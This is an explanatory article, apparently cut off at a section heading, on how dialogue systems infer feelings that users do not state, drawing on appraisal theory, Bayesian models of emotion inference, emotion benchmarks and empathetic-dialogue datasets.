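# How Dialogue Systems Infer Feelings That Users Do Not State

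## What an unstated feeling is and what a system has to go on

People often tell a dialogue system, a program that converses in ordinary language, about something that happened to them without saying how they feel about it. An unstated feeling is an emotion that the user has but does not name, so the system must infer it from what the user describes. Users may want advice, company or help with a task, and a good reply often depends on getting the feeling roughly right.

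Suppose a user writes, "My sister got the promotion we had both applied for. I took her out to dinner." The user may be disappointed at losing the job, proud of their sister, envious of her, or relieved, because they applied out of a sense of duty and dreaded the extra hours. They may feel several of these things at once. The wording does not settle which. The promotion is good news for the sister and, on the face of it, bad news for the user, who had also applied. The dinner could equally have been a celebration or something the user sat through out of family obligation.

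Psychology can at least explain why envy is on the list. *Influence of Group Identification on Malicious and Benign Envy*, a developmental study, gives the conditions for envy that research with adults treats as central: the two people are close or similar, one compares themselves with the other, and the comparison concerns something that matters to the envious person's self-image. Closeness also makes it easier to think "it could have been me." *Displaying pride* restates a related model from social psychology, in which people who competed with a high achiever think less well of themselves when they compare themselves with that person. Two siblings who apply for the same job meet all of these conditions, provided the user cared about the job. But the message doesn't indicate how much the user cared, and many people who lose to a sibling are glad for them.

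### The basic terms

An emotion is a fairly brief response to a particular event, whereas a mood is more diffuse and has no single trigger. Bonard and Cortal (2024), in *Improving Language Models for Emotion Analysis*, describe a typical emotional episode as a set of linked changes: an appraisal, a tendency to act, changes in the body, and the subjective feeling. An appraisal is the person's evaluation of the event, for example whether it helps their goals and whether they could control it. In their illustration, Sam is afraid of a mouse in the kitchen because he sees it as a threat, while Maria is angry about the mouse because she sees it as an intruder. Valence is how pleasant or unpleasant a feeling is. Pride and relief are pleasant, while envy and disappointment are unpleasant, so the possible feelings behind the promotion message differ even in valence.

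Theorists have long disputed whether a person can feel something pleasant and something unpleasant at the same moment. Some put pleasure and displeasure at opposite ends of a single scale, which rules out feeling both, and attribute reports of mixed feelings to confusion in the reporting. Others allow only a rapid switch from one emotion to the next. Berrios, Totterdell and Kellett (2015), in *Eliciting mixed emotions*, pooled 63 experiments that tried to produce mixed feelings and found a moderate to large effect (a standardised 0.77). In one method, participants hold down one button while they feel good and another while they feel bad, and the experimenters measure how long they hold both. This does not exclude very fast alternation, which Berrios and colleagues accept as one route to a mixed feeling. The dispute matters little for a dialogue system, because the user could feel proud and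 hurt during one dinner, by turns or together, and a single label would miss part of that either way.

The label for a feeling can come from the user or from an observer. If the user later adds "honestly, I'm relieved", that is a self-report label, the emotion the user says they felt. If a stranger or a model reads the message and labels it "envious", that is an observer label. The two can differ, which makes it hard to say what a correct inference would be. Etienne, Battistelli and Lecorvé (2022), in *A (Psycho-)Linguistically Motivated Scheme for Annotating and Exploring Emotions*, reviewed earlier work on emotion in text and found that many projects do not specify whose emotions their labels describe.

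### Four ways emotion appears in text

Bonard and Cortal follow the linguist Raphael Micheli in distinguishing three ways a writer can convey an emotion. The writer can label it ("I'm sad") or display it through the manner of the utterance, with an interjection ("Damn!") or an exclamation mark. The writer can also suggest it by describing a situation that people in a given culture connect with a feeling ("She gave me a gift"). Etienne and colleagues draw on research about how children understand stories to add a fourth way, which is to describe emotional behaviour such as crying or smiling.

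All four ways of expressing emotion appear within a few lines of a French children's news story analysed in the paper, about a girl called Inès whose building was in danger of collapse. The French words for "very scared" label her fear. The walls that kept cracking and the house about to fall on her family suggest it. The ellipsis at the end of her sentence displays it, and her behaviour shows it when she whispers and curls up on the sofa.

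The promotion message only suggests a feeling. Its second sentence describes something the user did, but unlike crying, buying someone dinner has no settled emotional meaning, so the reader must interpret it like any other event.

Suggestion is also the hardest mode for readers and programs to recognise. In *Emotion Identification for French in Written Texts* (2024), the same three researchers trained a classifier on nearly 28,000 sentences from French children's texts, which experts had annotated with the four modes. Suggested emotion was the most common mode but the hardest to detect, with an F1 score of .45, against .63 for behaviour, .70 for displayed emotion and .81 for labelled emotion. (The F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of assigned labels that are right with the share of right labels that the program finds.) The classifier was small even for its day, so its scores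 are out of date. The gap between labelled and suggested emotion seems more likely to last, because it also appears in people. Bonard and Cortal cite studies in which children between six and ten understood labelled emotions better than suggested ones.

Test designers can turn text that states a feeling into text that leaves it unstated. *Tears or Cheers?* (2026) is a benchmark (a standard test for comparing models) on how emotional responses differ between cultures. A rewriting step deletes phrases such as "fostering a sense of unity and pride" from its stories but leaves the plot and actions unchanged, so a model has to reason from what happened.

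### Why the words are not enough

A reader can largely recognize the feeling in "I'm sad" from the dictionary meanings of its words. Those meanings are almost no help with "The ship has black sails", an example that Bonard and Cortal take from Greek legend. Aegeus sees black sails on the returning ship and concludes that his son Theseus is dead. The sentence expresses despair when he says it, though nothing in its vocabulary or grammar connects sails with grief.

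They use the case to contrast two accounts of communication. In what they call the dictionary analysis, a speaker encodes information and a hearer who shares the code decodes it. In the detective analysis, which goes back to the philosopher Paul Grice, the hearer looks for the simplest and most likely explanation of the evidence. That evidence consists of the code, what people expect of each other in conversation (above all, that they will say something relevant), and common ground, the information that both sides presume they share. When Peter asks Mary whether John has paid her back and she answers "He forgot to go to the bank", Peter understands "no", because he expects her to answer his question and they both know what banks are for.

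A system has to infer the user's feelings from the promotion message in the same way. The user chose to tell this story, so it presumably matters to them. They also included "we had both applied for", which someone who only wanted to share a sister's good news could have left out. That clause is probably the best evidence in the message that the user's own loss is on their mind, but it is still weak evidence. The user may have included it to explain why the dinner was generous, or because they find the situation funny.

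The rest has to come from common ground, such as the assumptions that people usually want the promotions they apply for, that two candidates can seldom both have the post, that siblings compare themselves, and that a dinner out marks good news. These assumptions are generally true but may not hold for this user. Bonard and Cortal give the example of a compliment, which normally pleases the person who receives it, though perhaps not when it comes from their archenemy. Etienne and colleagues tie suggested emotion to social convention, and specify that a present goes with joy "in our western European culture". A reader who applies the wrong conventions can infer the wrong feeling even if they understand every word.

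One would expect more of the story to help. If the user had mentioned that a manager pushed them into applying, relief would be more likely; if they had mentioned that this was their third rejection in two years, disappointment would be. Schäfer and Klinger (2025), in *Disambiguation of Emotion Annotations by Contextualizing Events in Plausible Narratives*, tried this systematically. They had a language model write short events and, for each one, several four-sentence backstories meant to lead to different emotions. In one event, a loudspeaker suddenly goes silent. This brings guilt to someone who skipped the safety checks before a friend's charity event, relief to someone whose voice it had been amplifying to a painful level, fear to someone at a survival camp where it warns of toxic air, and pride to someone who spent the morning installing a backup.

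The backstories are persuasive, but they did not make readers agree more overall. The test covered ten events with 13 backstories each, one for every emotion on the list and one for no emotion. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement among the annotators was .24 for the bare events and .19 with the more carefully planned backstories. Readers recognised some of the intended feelings fairly often (sadness in 15 of 30 judgements) and others hardly at all (joy in 2 of 30, where they usually chose pride or relief). Schäfer and Klinger reply that few events can plausibly carry all 13 readings, and they do find clearer judgements for most backstories when they compare only the relevant ones. That is fair, but the improvement then depends on which backstories are kept. Whatever one makes of the result, their initial distinction between two sources of doubt about a message is useful.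 Extra facts can resolve doubt that arises because the writer left facts out, but not doubt that arises because readers interpret the same facts differently.

### What reaches a language model

Most current dialogue systems run on a language model, a program that has learned from a large amount of text to continue a text plausibly and that its developers have trained further to be useful in conversation. The model generates each reply from the conversation so far and any instructions from the company that runs the service. Some services also include stored notes from earlier conversations, which may record that the user has complained about this job for months. A text conversation usually doesn't include the user's face or voice, and the model has no information about how many versions of a message the user deleted.

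In typed text, capitals, repeated punctuation, stretched letters and emoji can partly substitute for tone of voice. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Kumar and Jaidka (2026) showed 513 people social media posts that their writers had tagged with an emotion, some with these cues intact and some without. With the cues, readers correctly identified the emotion in 1.32 more of every eight literal posts and 0.92 more of every eight sarcastic ones.

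The promotion message has no such cues, only two plain sentences ending in full stops. Readers infer feelings from plain writing too. In focus groups that Kumar and Jaidka ran with 25 people, one group decided that a post about a crush talking to another girl could not be angry, because an angry writer would have used capitals. They settled on disappointment or resigned sadness. When a post was unclear, participants leaned towards darker readings than the author's own label supported. A human reader could easily hear hurt in the flatness of the promotion message, although some people write in full sentences whatever they feel.

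A camera might add less than expected. *AffectReveal* (2026) reports a video experiment in which Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus recognised 24% of emotions (averaged across the emotion categories) from the picture alone. With a written description of the event, stripped of emotion labels, the figure rose to 39%. The score was still low, but the gain came from knowing what had happened to the person on screen. *Emotion Experience, Expression, and Perception* (2026) reports a similar gap for social media posts. Models that learned from the posts did worse than models that learned from the writers' own descriptions of the events behind them, again without the target emotion words, probably because posts leave so much out. In the promotion message, too, the system has only two sentences, which leave out much that the writer knows, such as how the interview went, how the sister broke the news and what the two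 of them talked about at dinner.

### Inferring, responding and sharing

The word "empathy" covers three abilities. A friend who reads the promotion message might work out that the user is hurt, say something that helps, and feel hurt on the user's behalf. These abilities can occur separately. A con artist can be excellent at working out what people feel without sharing it, and a tactful stranger can say the right thing with very little idea of what is going on. Inferring a feeling from text and replying well to it do not depend on whether a language model could share the feeling, which is a question about machine experience. A dialogue system's usefulness to the person typing depends on inference and response.

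Tests also show that a model can recognise a feeling without replying to it well. *EmotionQueen* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gave eleven language models short statements from imaginary users and scored separately whether each model recognised the emotion and whether it replied with empathy. On the statements meant to carry an implicit emotion, GPT-3.5 scored 100% for recognition and 21.5% for its replies, while LLaMA2-70B scored 99.1% and 92.5%. The paper reports almost no correlation between the two measures. Part of the reason must be that nearly every model scored close to the maximum on recognition, which left little variation to correlate with the reply scores. The recognition task was also easier than its name implies. In one of the "implicit" examples, the user names the emotion, saying they have been feeling "a bit anxious lately". The models are also long out of date. Even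 with these limits, GPT-3.5's scores are enough to show that recognising a feeling doesn't guarantee a good reply.

To reply to a message, a system infers what the user feels, decides what to do with that inference, and words the reply. Each of these steps can fail separately. The inference fails if the system takes the dinner as proof that the user feels only pride, and cheerfully congratulates someone who is miserable. The decision fails if the system reasonably infers that the user may be envious, but tells them so when they only wanted help with a card for their sister. The wording fails if the system infers some disappointment, sensibly decides to leave room for it, and then writes "You must be devastated". Asking "How are you feeling about it?" would have left the user free to say that they never wanted the job.

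## How people and models reason from an event to a feeling

To infer disappointment from the promotion message, a reader has to fill in what losing the job meant to the user. Most psychological accounts of how people infer unstated feelings therefore place the user's appraisal (their own evaluation of the event) between the event and the emotion.

### Appraisal theory

According to Ellsworth and Scherer (2003), in *Appraisal Processes in Emotion*, the psychologist Magda Arnold first used the word "appraisal" in 1960 to mean a direct, intuitive judgement of whether something is good or bad for oneself. Richard Lazarus later distinguished judging what a situation means for one's well-being from judging whether one can cope with it. In the 1980s several researchers, mostly working independently, listed the judgements that separate one emotion from another. The lists differ in length and arrangement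 but overlap heavily.

Klaus Scherer proposed that people make the judgements in sequence. First, something changes and catches the person's attention. It then strikes them as pleasant or unpleasant, often too quickly for them to notice this as a separate step. If it is unpleasant, they go on to judge whether it matters to them, whether they understand what is going on, who caused it, whether anyone can control it, whether they themselves can, and whether someone has broken a rule. Appraisal theorists generally treat the process as automatic and often unconscious, but they disagree about whether the order is fixed and whether every judgement is needed each time.

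Small changes in how a person appraises an event change the feeling. In an example from Ellsworth and Scherer, a person feels irritated when someone else causes them mild trouble. If the person also feels firmly in control and thinks the other has broken a social or moral norm, the irritation may become a rather enjoyable indignation. If the intensity is very high and control is slipping away, it may become a desperate rage. People also appraise their own emotions, so a user who notices that they envy their sister may feel ashamed of it.

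An appraisal dimension is one question within an appraisal. Yeo and Ong (2024), in *Supplementary Online Materials for Associations Between Cognitive Appraisals and Emotions*, define 47 dimensions that researchers have measured and pick out 24 for general use. Goal congruence is whether the event helps or hinders what the person wants. Accountability is whether the person, someone else or circumstances caused it. Control is whether anyone can influence the situation. This is separate from accountability, because the user might hold the hiring panel responsible for the decision and still believe that an appeal could reverse it. Certainty is how well the person understands what is happening. Some dimensions matter only for a few emotions. For example, only researchers studying envy have measured whether a person wants something that someone else has. That question is essential for the promotion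 message, and so is whether the user thinks their sister deserved the job.

Some links between appraisals and emotions are very clear in people's reports. *Intensity and Duration of Negative Emotions* gives average appraisal ratings for six emotions. Anger averaged 5.82 for another person's responsibility and 2.02 for one's own, while guilt averaged 1.73 and 5.79. Sadness had the highest rating for importance, at 5.80.

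Other links between appraisals and emotions are weaker. Yeo and Ong's meta-analysis, *Associations between cognitive appraisals and emotions* (2024), pooled 2,634 results from 309 studies. Of the links that earlier theorists had predicted, 75% were statistically significant, with an average correlation of .33. The meta-analysis also found many links that nobody had predicted, with an average correlation of .27. A correlation of .33 is respectable in psychology, but it means that the answer to a single appraisal question typically accounts for about 11% of the variation in an emotion (.33 squared). Several answers together should account for more, but a system couldn't reliably infer how a user felt only from the fact that they had lost something they wanted.

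Correlations between appraisals and feelings also don't show which causes which. Someone who is already angry may decide afterwards that another person was to blame, and Ellsworth and Scherer accept that anger makes people readier to see others as the cause of new events. *The Dynamic Interplay between Appraisal and Core Affect in Daily Life* gets a little further by relating people's appraisals at one moment to changes in their feelings by the next. People who judged an event advantageous, or felt able to cope with it, later felt more pleasant. Contrary to the researchers' expectation, judging an event important did not predict a rise in arousal. Blaming someone else predicted *more* pleasant feelings later. The direction of cause matters less for a dialogue system than for a psychologist, because a reliable association supports an inference either way. It matters more if the system is meant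 to explain to users why they feel as they do.

### A small map from appraisals to emotions

*Human-like Affective Cognition in Foundation Models* (Gandhi, Lynch and colleagues, 2024) uses a version of appraisal theory simple enough to generate test questions. It takes two dimensions at a time, gives each a yes or a no, and assigns one emotion to each combination.

| Did the person get what they wanted? | Did they have control over the outcome? | Emotion |
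|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Joyful |
| Yes | No | Grateful |
| No | Yes | Frustrated |
| No | No | Disappointed |

The table helps interpret the promotion message. A user who wanted the job should feel frustrated if they think a better interview would have won it, and disappointed if they think the panel had already decided. The table has no cell for envy, because neither question is about the sister, and no cell for relief. Gandhi and colleagues derive relief from a second pair of dimensions, safety and expectedness. A safe outcome gives relief if the person expected it and surprise if they did not, while an unsafe outcome gives resignation if they expected it and devastation if they did not.

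The message doesn't answer the questions, so a reader has to weigh several possible appraisals at once. Adding questions until every emotion had its own cell would be easier.

### Inference as reasoning about another mind

People know that spilling coffee, missing a bus and falling off a bicycle all tend to feel bad, without having memorised each case. In *Affective cognition*, Ong, Zaki and Goodman (2015) argue that observers reduce events to a few relevant features (here, unexpectedly losing something) and reason from them with a "lay theory" of emotion. A lay theory is a set of everyday beliefs about what causes feelings and what feelings cause. Ong and colleagues express these beliefs as probabilities, which makes it possible to check whether people's judgements are consistent with one another.

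With appraisals as the features, the calculation from a story to an emotion is:

P(emotion | story) = Σ P(emotion | appraisal) × P(appraisal | story)

The vertical bar means "given", and Σ means a sum over all the appraisals the person might have made. For each one, the reader asks how likely it is given the story, and how likely the emotion would be if the person had made that appraisal. The formula assumes that the story affects the feeling only through the appraisal.

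Here is the promotion message with invented numbers. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 0.7 chance that the user badly wanted the job. Suppose also that disappointment has a probability of 0.8 in someone who badly wanted it and 0.2 in someone who did not, since losing can sting anyway. The probability of disappointment is then:

0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62

The user then mentions that they were already planning to resign. Few people who badly wanted a promotion would say this, so give the remark a likelihood of 0.05 if the user wanted the job and 0.45 if they did not. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives a new chance that they wanted it:

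(0.7 × 0.05) ÷ (0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.45) = 0.035 ÷ 0.17 ≈ 0.21

The estimate of disappointment also falls, to about 0.32. The user still has not mentioned a feeling, but their remark changed the estimate of what they wanted, which changed the estimate of what they feel.

Only the ratio of the two likelihoods matters, so the reader doesn't need to know how often people mention resigning. Here the remark is judged nine times likelier from someone who did not want the job. That judgement can easily be wrong, because people who lose something they badly wanted sometimes save face by saying they were leaving anyway. A reader who thinks this is common might raise the likelihood of the remark from someone who wanted the job from 0.05 to 0.2. The chance that the user wanted the job and the chance of disappointment then both fall only to about 0.51. Nearly all the difficulty lies in choosing the numbers.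 What a system should say at 0.62 or 0.32 depends on more than the probability.

An observer can also use the same beliefs to reason backward from a feeling. If the user had begun by saying they were disappointed, the chance that they badly wanted the job would have risen from 0.7 to 0.56 ÷ 0.62, or about 0.90. Observers can infer outcomes this way too. In an example from Ong and colleagues, someone frowning at a bus stop has probably just missed a bus. Backward reasoning is useful in conversation because users often name one feeling but leave the reason for it, or a second feeling, unstated.

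Ong and colleagues tested the idea with a simple gambling game, in which observers judged how players felt after a wheel decided their winnings. Winning $100 is exciting for someone who expected $50 but disappointing for someone who expected $200, so observers need to know more than the amount. According to a later summary by Houlihan and colleagues, three quantities captured observers' judgements of eight emotions well: the amount won, the gap between that amount and what the player could expect, and the size of that gap regardless of direction. Ong and colleagues also report that observers' inferences from emotions back to outcomes closely followed Bayes' rule. However, the game leaves out most of what makes the promotion message difficult, because its players make no choices and no family members are involved.

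### Inferring what a person wanted from what they did

In the television game "Split or Steal", two players promise each other to share a pot of money, then secretly choose whether to split or steal it. If both split, each takes half. If only one steals, that player takes everything, and if both steal, neither gets anything. For *Emotion prediction as computation over a generative theory of mind* (2023), Houlihan, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues showed observers a photograph of a player, the size of the pot and both players' choices, and asked how strongly the player would feel each of 20 emotions.

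A player whose opponent steals leaves with nothing, whether the player split or stole. Observers still predicted more envy and contempt if the player had split, and more guilt if the player had stolen. Because the payoff is the same, observers must be using the player's choice as evidence of what the player cared about and expected.

Houlihan and colleagues built a computer model that does the same in three steps. It begins by simulating players who differ in how much they value money, how much they mind ending up worse off or better off than the other player, how much they care what the audience thinks of them, and how far they trust their opponent. Each simulated player usually, but not always, makes the choice with the higher expected value:

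P(choice | values, beliefs) ∝ exp(λ × expected value of the choice)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and a larger λ makes the player more consistent. The model then uses Bayes' rule to estimate a real player's values and beliefs from that player's choice.

In the second step, the model uses those values and beliefs to compute appraisals: how much the player got of each thing they cared about, how that compares with what they expected, and how things would have gone if either player had chosen differently. The third step converts the appraisals into strengths for the 20 emotions, using weights that the researchers estimated from the answers of 554 observers. Envy, for instance, rises when a player ends up further behind than they expected and would not have been behind if the opponent had chosen differently.

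Houlihan and colleagues then compared the model's predictions with the judgements of 1,512 other observers. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the model scored .854. When they stopped the model from using the player's choice as evidence about values, the score fell to .762. When they removed every value except money, it fell to .663, and the model largely lost its ability to predict envy, guilt, gratitude and respect. For a pot of a given size, observers expected about as much joy from a player who shared half as from one who stole it all, though the thief won twice the money. This finding is especially relevant to siblings and promotions.

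Observers also adjusted their predictions when they knew a little about the player. They thought a software engineer at Google would mind losing out more than a city councillor about to run for the state senate would, and they predicted more envy for the engineer if the opponent stole. The full model captured some of these adjustments (.439), while the two reduced versions captured almost none (.089 and .116). The full model's score is modest partly because the observers disagreed with one another. The adjustments also rest on stereotypes about jobs, which may be wrong about any particular engineer.

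In the promotion message, the dinner corresponds to the player's choice. Someone might take their sister out to dinner because they are glad for her or because they want to appear glad, and the model of Houlihan and colleagues treats these as separate motives. A person with either motive could also have badly wanted the job. So the dinner is decent evidence that the user values their sister or their own reputation for generosity, but very little evidence that they aren't disappointed.

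The method requires someone to specify in advance what the person might care about, which is manageable for a game with two choices and a pot of money. Houlihan and colleagues acknowledge that most real interactions are much harder to break down. Saxe and Houlihan (2017), in *Formalizing emotion concepts within a Bayesian model of theory of mind*, make a similar point about two earlier projects. In one, a simple program used human ratings of 25 appraisal features to pick the right emotion out of 14 for 51% of 6,000 real-life events. In the other, a program used ratings of 38 appraisals to pick the right emotion out of 20 for 57% of 200 short stories, while people were right for 63%. Both programs relied on people to work out the appraisals, so a way to infer appraisals from a story was still needed.

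Human judges considered only 10% of that program's choices wrong, so the 51% makes its performance look worse than it was. In many of its misses, the program had chosen a different but reasonable emotion.

Saxe and Houlihan also note that reasoning forwards from events is biased by people's mistakes about each other. It produces very specific predictions, such as the smugness of an early riser who chose to get up at five and used the time well, but observers assume that others share their desires and values, and they underestimate how well people cope with setbacks. Inferences from faces are less specific, since the same expression can fit extreme joy or extreme distress, but they are relatively unbiased. In person, an observer can correct an overconfident guess by looking at the other person's face, but in a text conversation the correction has to come from what the user writes next.

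### How closely language models match people

In 2023 Houlihan and colleagues judged that language models did not yet come close to the causal reasoning that people develop in childhood. The experiment by Gandhi and colleagues tests that claim more directly for emotions, and its results are considerably more favorable to the models.

Each story in the study has an outcome, two appraisals and an emotion. In one, Amy is applying to college. She wants to attend either the local state college or a private liberal arts college, she thinks either that she can influence admissions or that they are mostly random, and she gets into one of the two colleges. That makes eight versions. For each version, the researchers hid the emotion, the outcome or one of the appraisals and asked for the missing piece, which gives 32 questions. They then asked all 32 again with a picture of a computer-generated face.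 They used twenty background stories, ten about goal congruence and control and ten about safety and expectedness, for a total of 1,280 questions. A language model wrote the story material but didn't have to judge any feelings, because the emotions came from the researchers' tables.

The researchers collected answers from 567 native English speakers, about 20 for each question. They measured agreement among people as how often each person chose the same answer as the majority of the others. Random guessing would give 25% agreement for emotions, which had four options, and 50% for everything else. They scored GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro by how often each chose the human majority's answer. All three are much less capable than the models in use today.

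| What was missing (text-only stories) | Agreement among people | Example of a model's agreement with the majority |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion (goal and control stories) | 64.0% | Claude, 62.3% |
| Whether the outcome matched the goal | 86.1% | GPT-4, 88.6% |
| Whether the person felt in control | 72.8% | Claude, 86.8% |
| Outcome (goal and control stories) | 91.7% | GPT-4, 80.9% |
| Outcome (safety and expectedness stories) | 76.1% | Claude, 89.2% |
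| Whether the person felt safe | 70.3% | Claude, 60.9% |

The models could reason in both directions, from appraisals to emotions and from emotions back to goals and outcomes. On some questions they matched the majority answer more often than the average participant did. That doesn't make them better judges of emotion, because when 64% of people agree on an answer, a program that always gives the most popular one scores 100%, while a thoughtful person who sees the story differently loses marks. Gandhi and colleagues partly address this by sampling 20 answers from each model and comparing their spread with that of human answers. On every task, the models matched the human spread better than evenly spread guesses would, though they did less well on safety and expectedness. For an ambiguous message, matching the spread of human answers is more useful than picking the most popular one.

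Asking a model to reason step by step before answering raised agreement with the majority by an average of 6.9 percentage points. The gain was much larger on some questions, such as whether an outcome matched a person's goal, where GPT-4's score rose from 71.1%, well below the human figure, to 88.6%. This fits the idea that the task involves working through appraisals, but not every condition improved, and on another benchmark, CAREBench, models' own reasoning could make their answers worse. Adding the face raised agreement on emotions by 8.9 points but lowered Claude's score for inferring outcomes in the goal and control stories from 87.0% to 73.1%.

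The theory matched people's judgments less well than the models did. In the safety and expectedness stories, people agreed with each other about the emotion 69.4% of the time, but with the label from the researchers' table only 41.5% of the time. Gandhi and colleagues therefore scored the models against the human majority instead of the table. That was the right decision, and the low agreement with the table is a reason to be cautious about tests that take their answers straight from theory. For example, the table assigns surprise to someone who is unexpectedly safe, but people might reasonably choose relief.

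The bigger limitation is that the stories state the appraisals. Amy's story specifies which college she wants and whether she thinks she can affect the decision. A question about her emotion therefore tests P(emotion | appraisal) but barely tests P(appraisal | story), which is the hard part of interpreting the promotion message. A model could do very well on these questions and still infer that everyone who applies for a promotion badly wants it.

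Amy is fictional, so nobody can ask her how she felt, and her feelings are whatever most participants say they are. Houlihan and colleagues state that they modelled observers' beliefs about emotion and did not test whether those beliefs are accurate. If people overestimate how badly a setback will hurt, a model that matches them perfectly will make the same mistake and still score very well on the test.

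### Do appraisals determine the feeling?

The main objection to this account comes from the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and other constructionists. On Barrett's view, people produce emotions by interpreting their bodily sensations and situation with concepts learned largely from their culture and language. An observer therefore could not infer one fixed emotion from a set of appraisals. Two users could evaluate the lost promotion in the same way and still have different experiences, because one grew up with a concept of the pride and hurt that come with a relative's success and the other knows only "disappointed".

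If constructionists are right, a user's emotion depends on the concepts the user has available as well as on the appraisal, so the formula's P(emotion | appraisal) term is incomplete. One could add those concepts as another variable, but a system usually has even less information about them than about whether the user wanted the job.

Appraisal theorists can accept a surprising amount of this. Ellsworth and Scherer, whose chapter sets out the theory in general and does not directly answer Barrett, also reject the idea of a small set of built-in emotions. They allow for an unlimited range of feelings between the named ones, including many kinds of "almost-anger". They add that many appraisal theorists regard appraisals as components of an emotion, so feeling afraid partly consists of finding something unpleasant, important and hard to cope with. Culture influences feelings by affecting how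 people interpret events. If a promotion reflects on the whole family in one culture and mainly on the individual in another, people in the two cultures will appraise a sister's promotion differently and feel differently about it.

Some evidence suggests that people across cultures understand emotions along similar dimensions. *Dynamic Facial Expression of Emotion and Observer Inference* describes a study of 24 emotion words in 28 languages, in which four dimensions were enough to map the words' meanings. In order of importance, they were valence, power, arousal and novelty. *Emotion appraisal dimensions inferred from vocal expressions are consistent across cultures* reports that the appraisals listeners infer from voices are consistent between Australia and India. A constructionist could reasonably reply that neither result settles the matter, because languages may share the broad dimensions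 and still divide them into different emotions, and listeners may agree about how a voice sounds without knowing what the speaker feels.

Saxe and Houlihan avoid the dispute by asking only how a person recognises anxiety in a friend. They leave open how that person's concept of anxiety shapes their own anxiety. An observer's theory of emotion can be worth modelling even if it is a poor one. A dialogue system can't avoid the dispute so easily, because it is supposed to respond to what the user feels, not what observers would expect.

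Appraisals still seem the best starting point for a system that has only a written account. Whether the user wanted the job affects how they feel under either theory, and the user can correct a wrong guess about it. The last step, from the appraisal to a named emotion, is less certain, particularly across languages and cultures. The experiment by Gandhi and colleagues can't show how much less certain, because all the participants who helped set its standard were native English speakers.

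## How dialogue systems are built and trained to infer feelings

To build systems that infer feelings from a written account, developers have used example conversations, a separate source of everyday knowledge, prompts for a general model to write out appraisals, and rewards for improving a simulated user's mood. Systems from before 2025 are obsolete because current assistants write far better replies, but researchers still use the older systems' data and some of their parts.

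### Learning from example conversations

*Towards Empathetic Open-domain Conversation Models* (Rashkin, Smith and colleagues, 2018) introduced EmpatheticDialogues, a collection of conversations that became a standard resource. The researchers hired 810 crowd workers in the United States. Each worker chose an emotion word from a short list and wrote a few sentences about a time when they had felt that way. They then told the story to a second worker in a chat of four to eight messages. The listener saw neither the emotion word nor the written description, and had to rely on what the first worker said in the chat. The short lists favoured words that few workers had picked, so the 24,850 conversations cover 32 emotions fairly evenly.

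One worker, whose emotion word was "proud", opened with "I finally got promoted today at work!", and the listener answered "Congrats! That's great!" A model trained on the collection takes the listener's part. It receives the messages so far, without the emotion word, and is trained to produce what the human listener wrote next. The basic design has no separate step for inferring feelings. If the model learns to infer them, it does so because that helps it predict the listener's reply.

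Training on EmpatheticDialogues made models' replies more empathetic. Rashkin and colleagues started with models already trained on 1.7 billion Reddit conversations. When a user mentioned that someone had come to their door with a gun, one of these models replied, "I'm not sure if you're joking or not." After the further training, the reply was "Oh no! What did you do?" Human raters scored empathy from 1 to 5, and this kind of model averaged 2.31 before the extra training and 3.25 after it. The human listeners' own replies averaged 4.19.

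Rashkin and colleagues also had a classifier guess the emotion and put the word in front of the message ("proud I finally got promoted!"). For a larger model that picked its replies from a stored list, this raised the empathy score from 3.71 to 3.93. Adding a topic instead, from a classifier trained on newsgroup posts, raised the score to 4.03, so the gain may not have depended on the added word naming an emotion.

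The collection's speakers also started with an emotion and looked for an experience to fit it, whereas a user starts with an experience and may have several feelings about it. A worker given the word "proud" is unlikely to describe a promotion that went to their sister, which could bring mixed feelings. Many speakers also named the feeling. "Scared" is among the most frequent words in the "afraid" conversations, and "mad" is among the most frequent in the "angry" ones. Because the model copies the listener, it also copies any misunderstanding of the speaker.

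### Adding everyday knowledge

Sabour, Zheng and Huang (2021) noted in *CEM* that models trained on EmpatheticDialogues often produced stock phrases such as "I am sorry to hear that", which suit many stories and require almost no inference. The models also picked the correct word for the speaker's emotion from 32 options only 30 to 34% of the time.

CEM, the system that Sabour and colleagues built, gets extra knowledge from COMET, a language model that other researchers had trained on a large collection of if-then statements about everyday events. Given an event, COMET produces short guesses about how the person involved reacts, what they want next, what they needed beforehand, what they intended, and what happens to them as a result. COMET can also guess the person's character, but Sabour and colleagues left this out because they reasoned that empathy does not involve judging people.

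In one of their examples, a speaker given the word "excited" wrote that they had decided they were ready for a puppy, "so I put the word out." CEM sends the latest message to COMET once for each of the five kinds of guess and gets five answers each time. Here the guesses about the speaker's reaction included "happy", "excited" and "hopeful", and the other kinds of guess included "to get a dog" and "to have a companion". CEM combines the guesses with its own numerical representation of the conversation and uses the reaction guesses to choose one of the 32 emotions. It then gives each kind of guess a weight and writes the reply "That is great! Did you get a good dog?"

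Three older models did worse with the same message. One replied that it was glad the speaker had not got a dog, and the other two replied as if the speaker were proud. The human listener in the original conversation hadn't understood the message either, and asked, "Put what word?"

COMET's guesses raised accuracy at choosing among 32 emotion words to 39.1%. Removing only the guesses about reactions lowered accuracy to 33.8%, and removing only those about wants, needs, intentions and effects lowered it to 36.4%. So modeling both the user's situation and their likely reaction helped, roughly as appraisal theory would predict. The scores are still low, but some of the errors must be harmless because several of the words are near-synonyms, such as "afraid" and "terrified".

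COMET's main weakness for this purpose is that it predicts how a typical person would react. It would probably return "disappointed" for someone who lost a promotion, whether or not this user wanted the job. It also receives only the latest message. If the user mentioned the promotion one message before the dinner, COMET would process the dinner without that context, and CEM would have to connect the two. CEM then averages the predicted reactions. "Happy" and "sad" could be alternative guesses about one feeling or two parts of a mixed feeling, and the average doesn't preserve the difference.

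Researchers have continued to use this design. *Dynamic Commonsense Coordination for Empathetic Response Generation* (2026) applies COMET both to the conversation and to the speaker's written description of the situation. The description is a questionable input for a dialogue system, since ordinary users don't supply one. In EmpatheticDialogues, the speaker also wrote it to match an emotion word, and Rashkin and colleagues hid it from their models and from the listeners.

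### Asking a general model to write out appraisals

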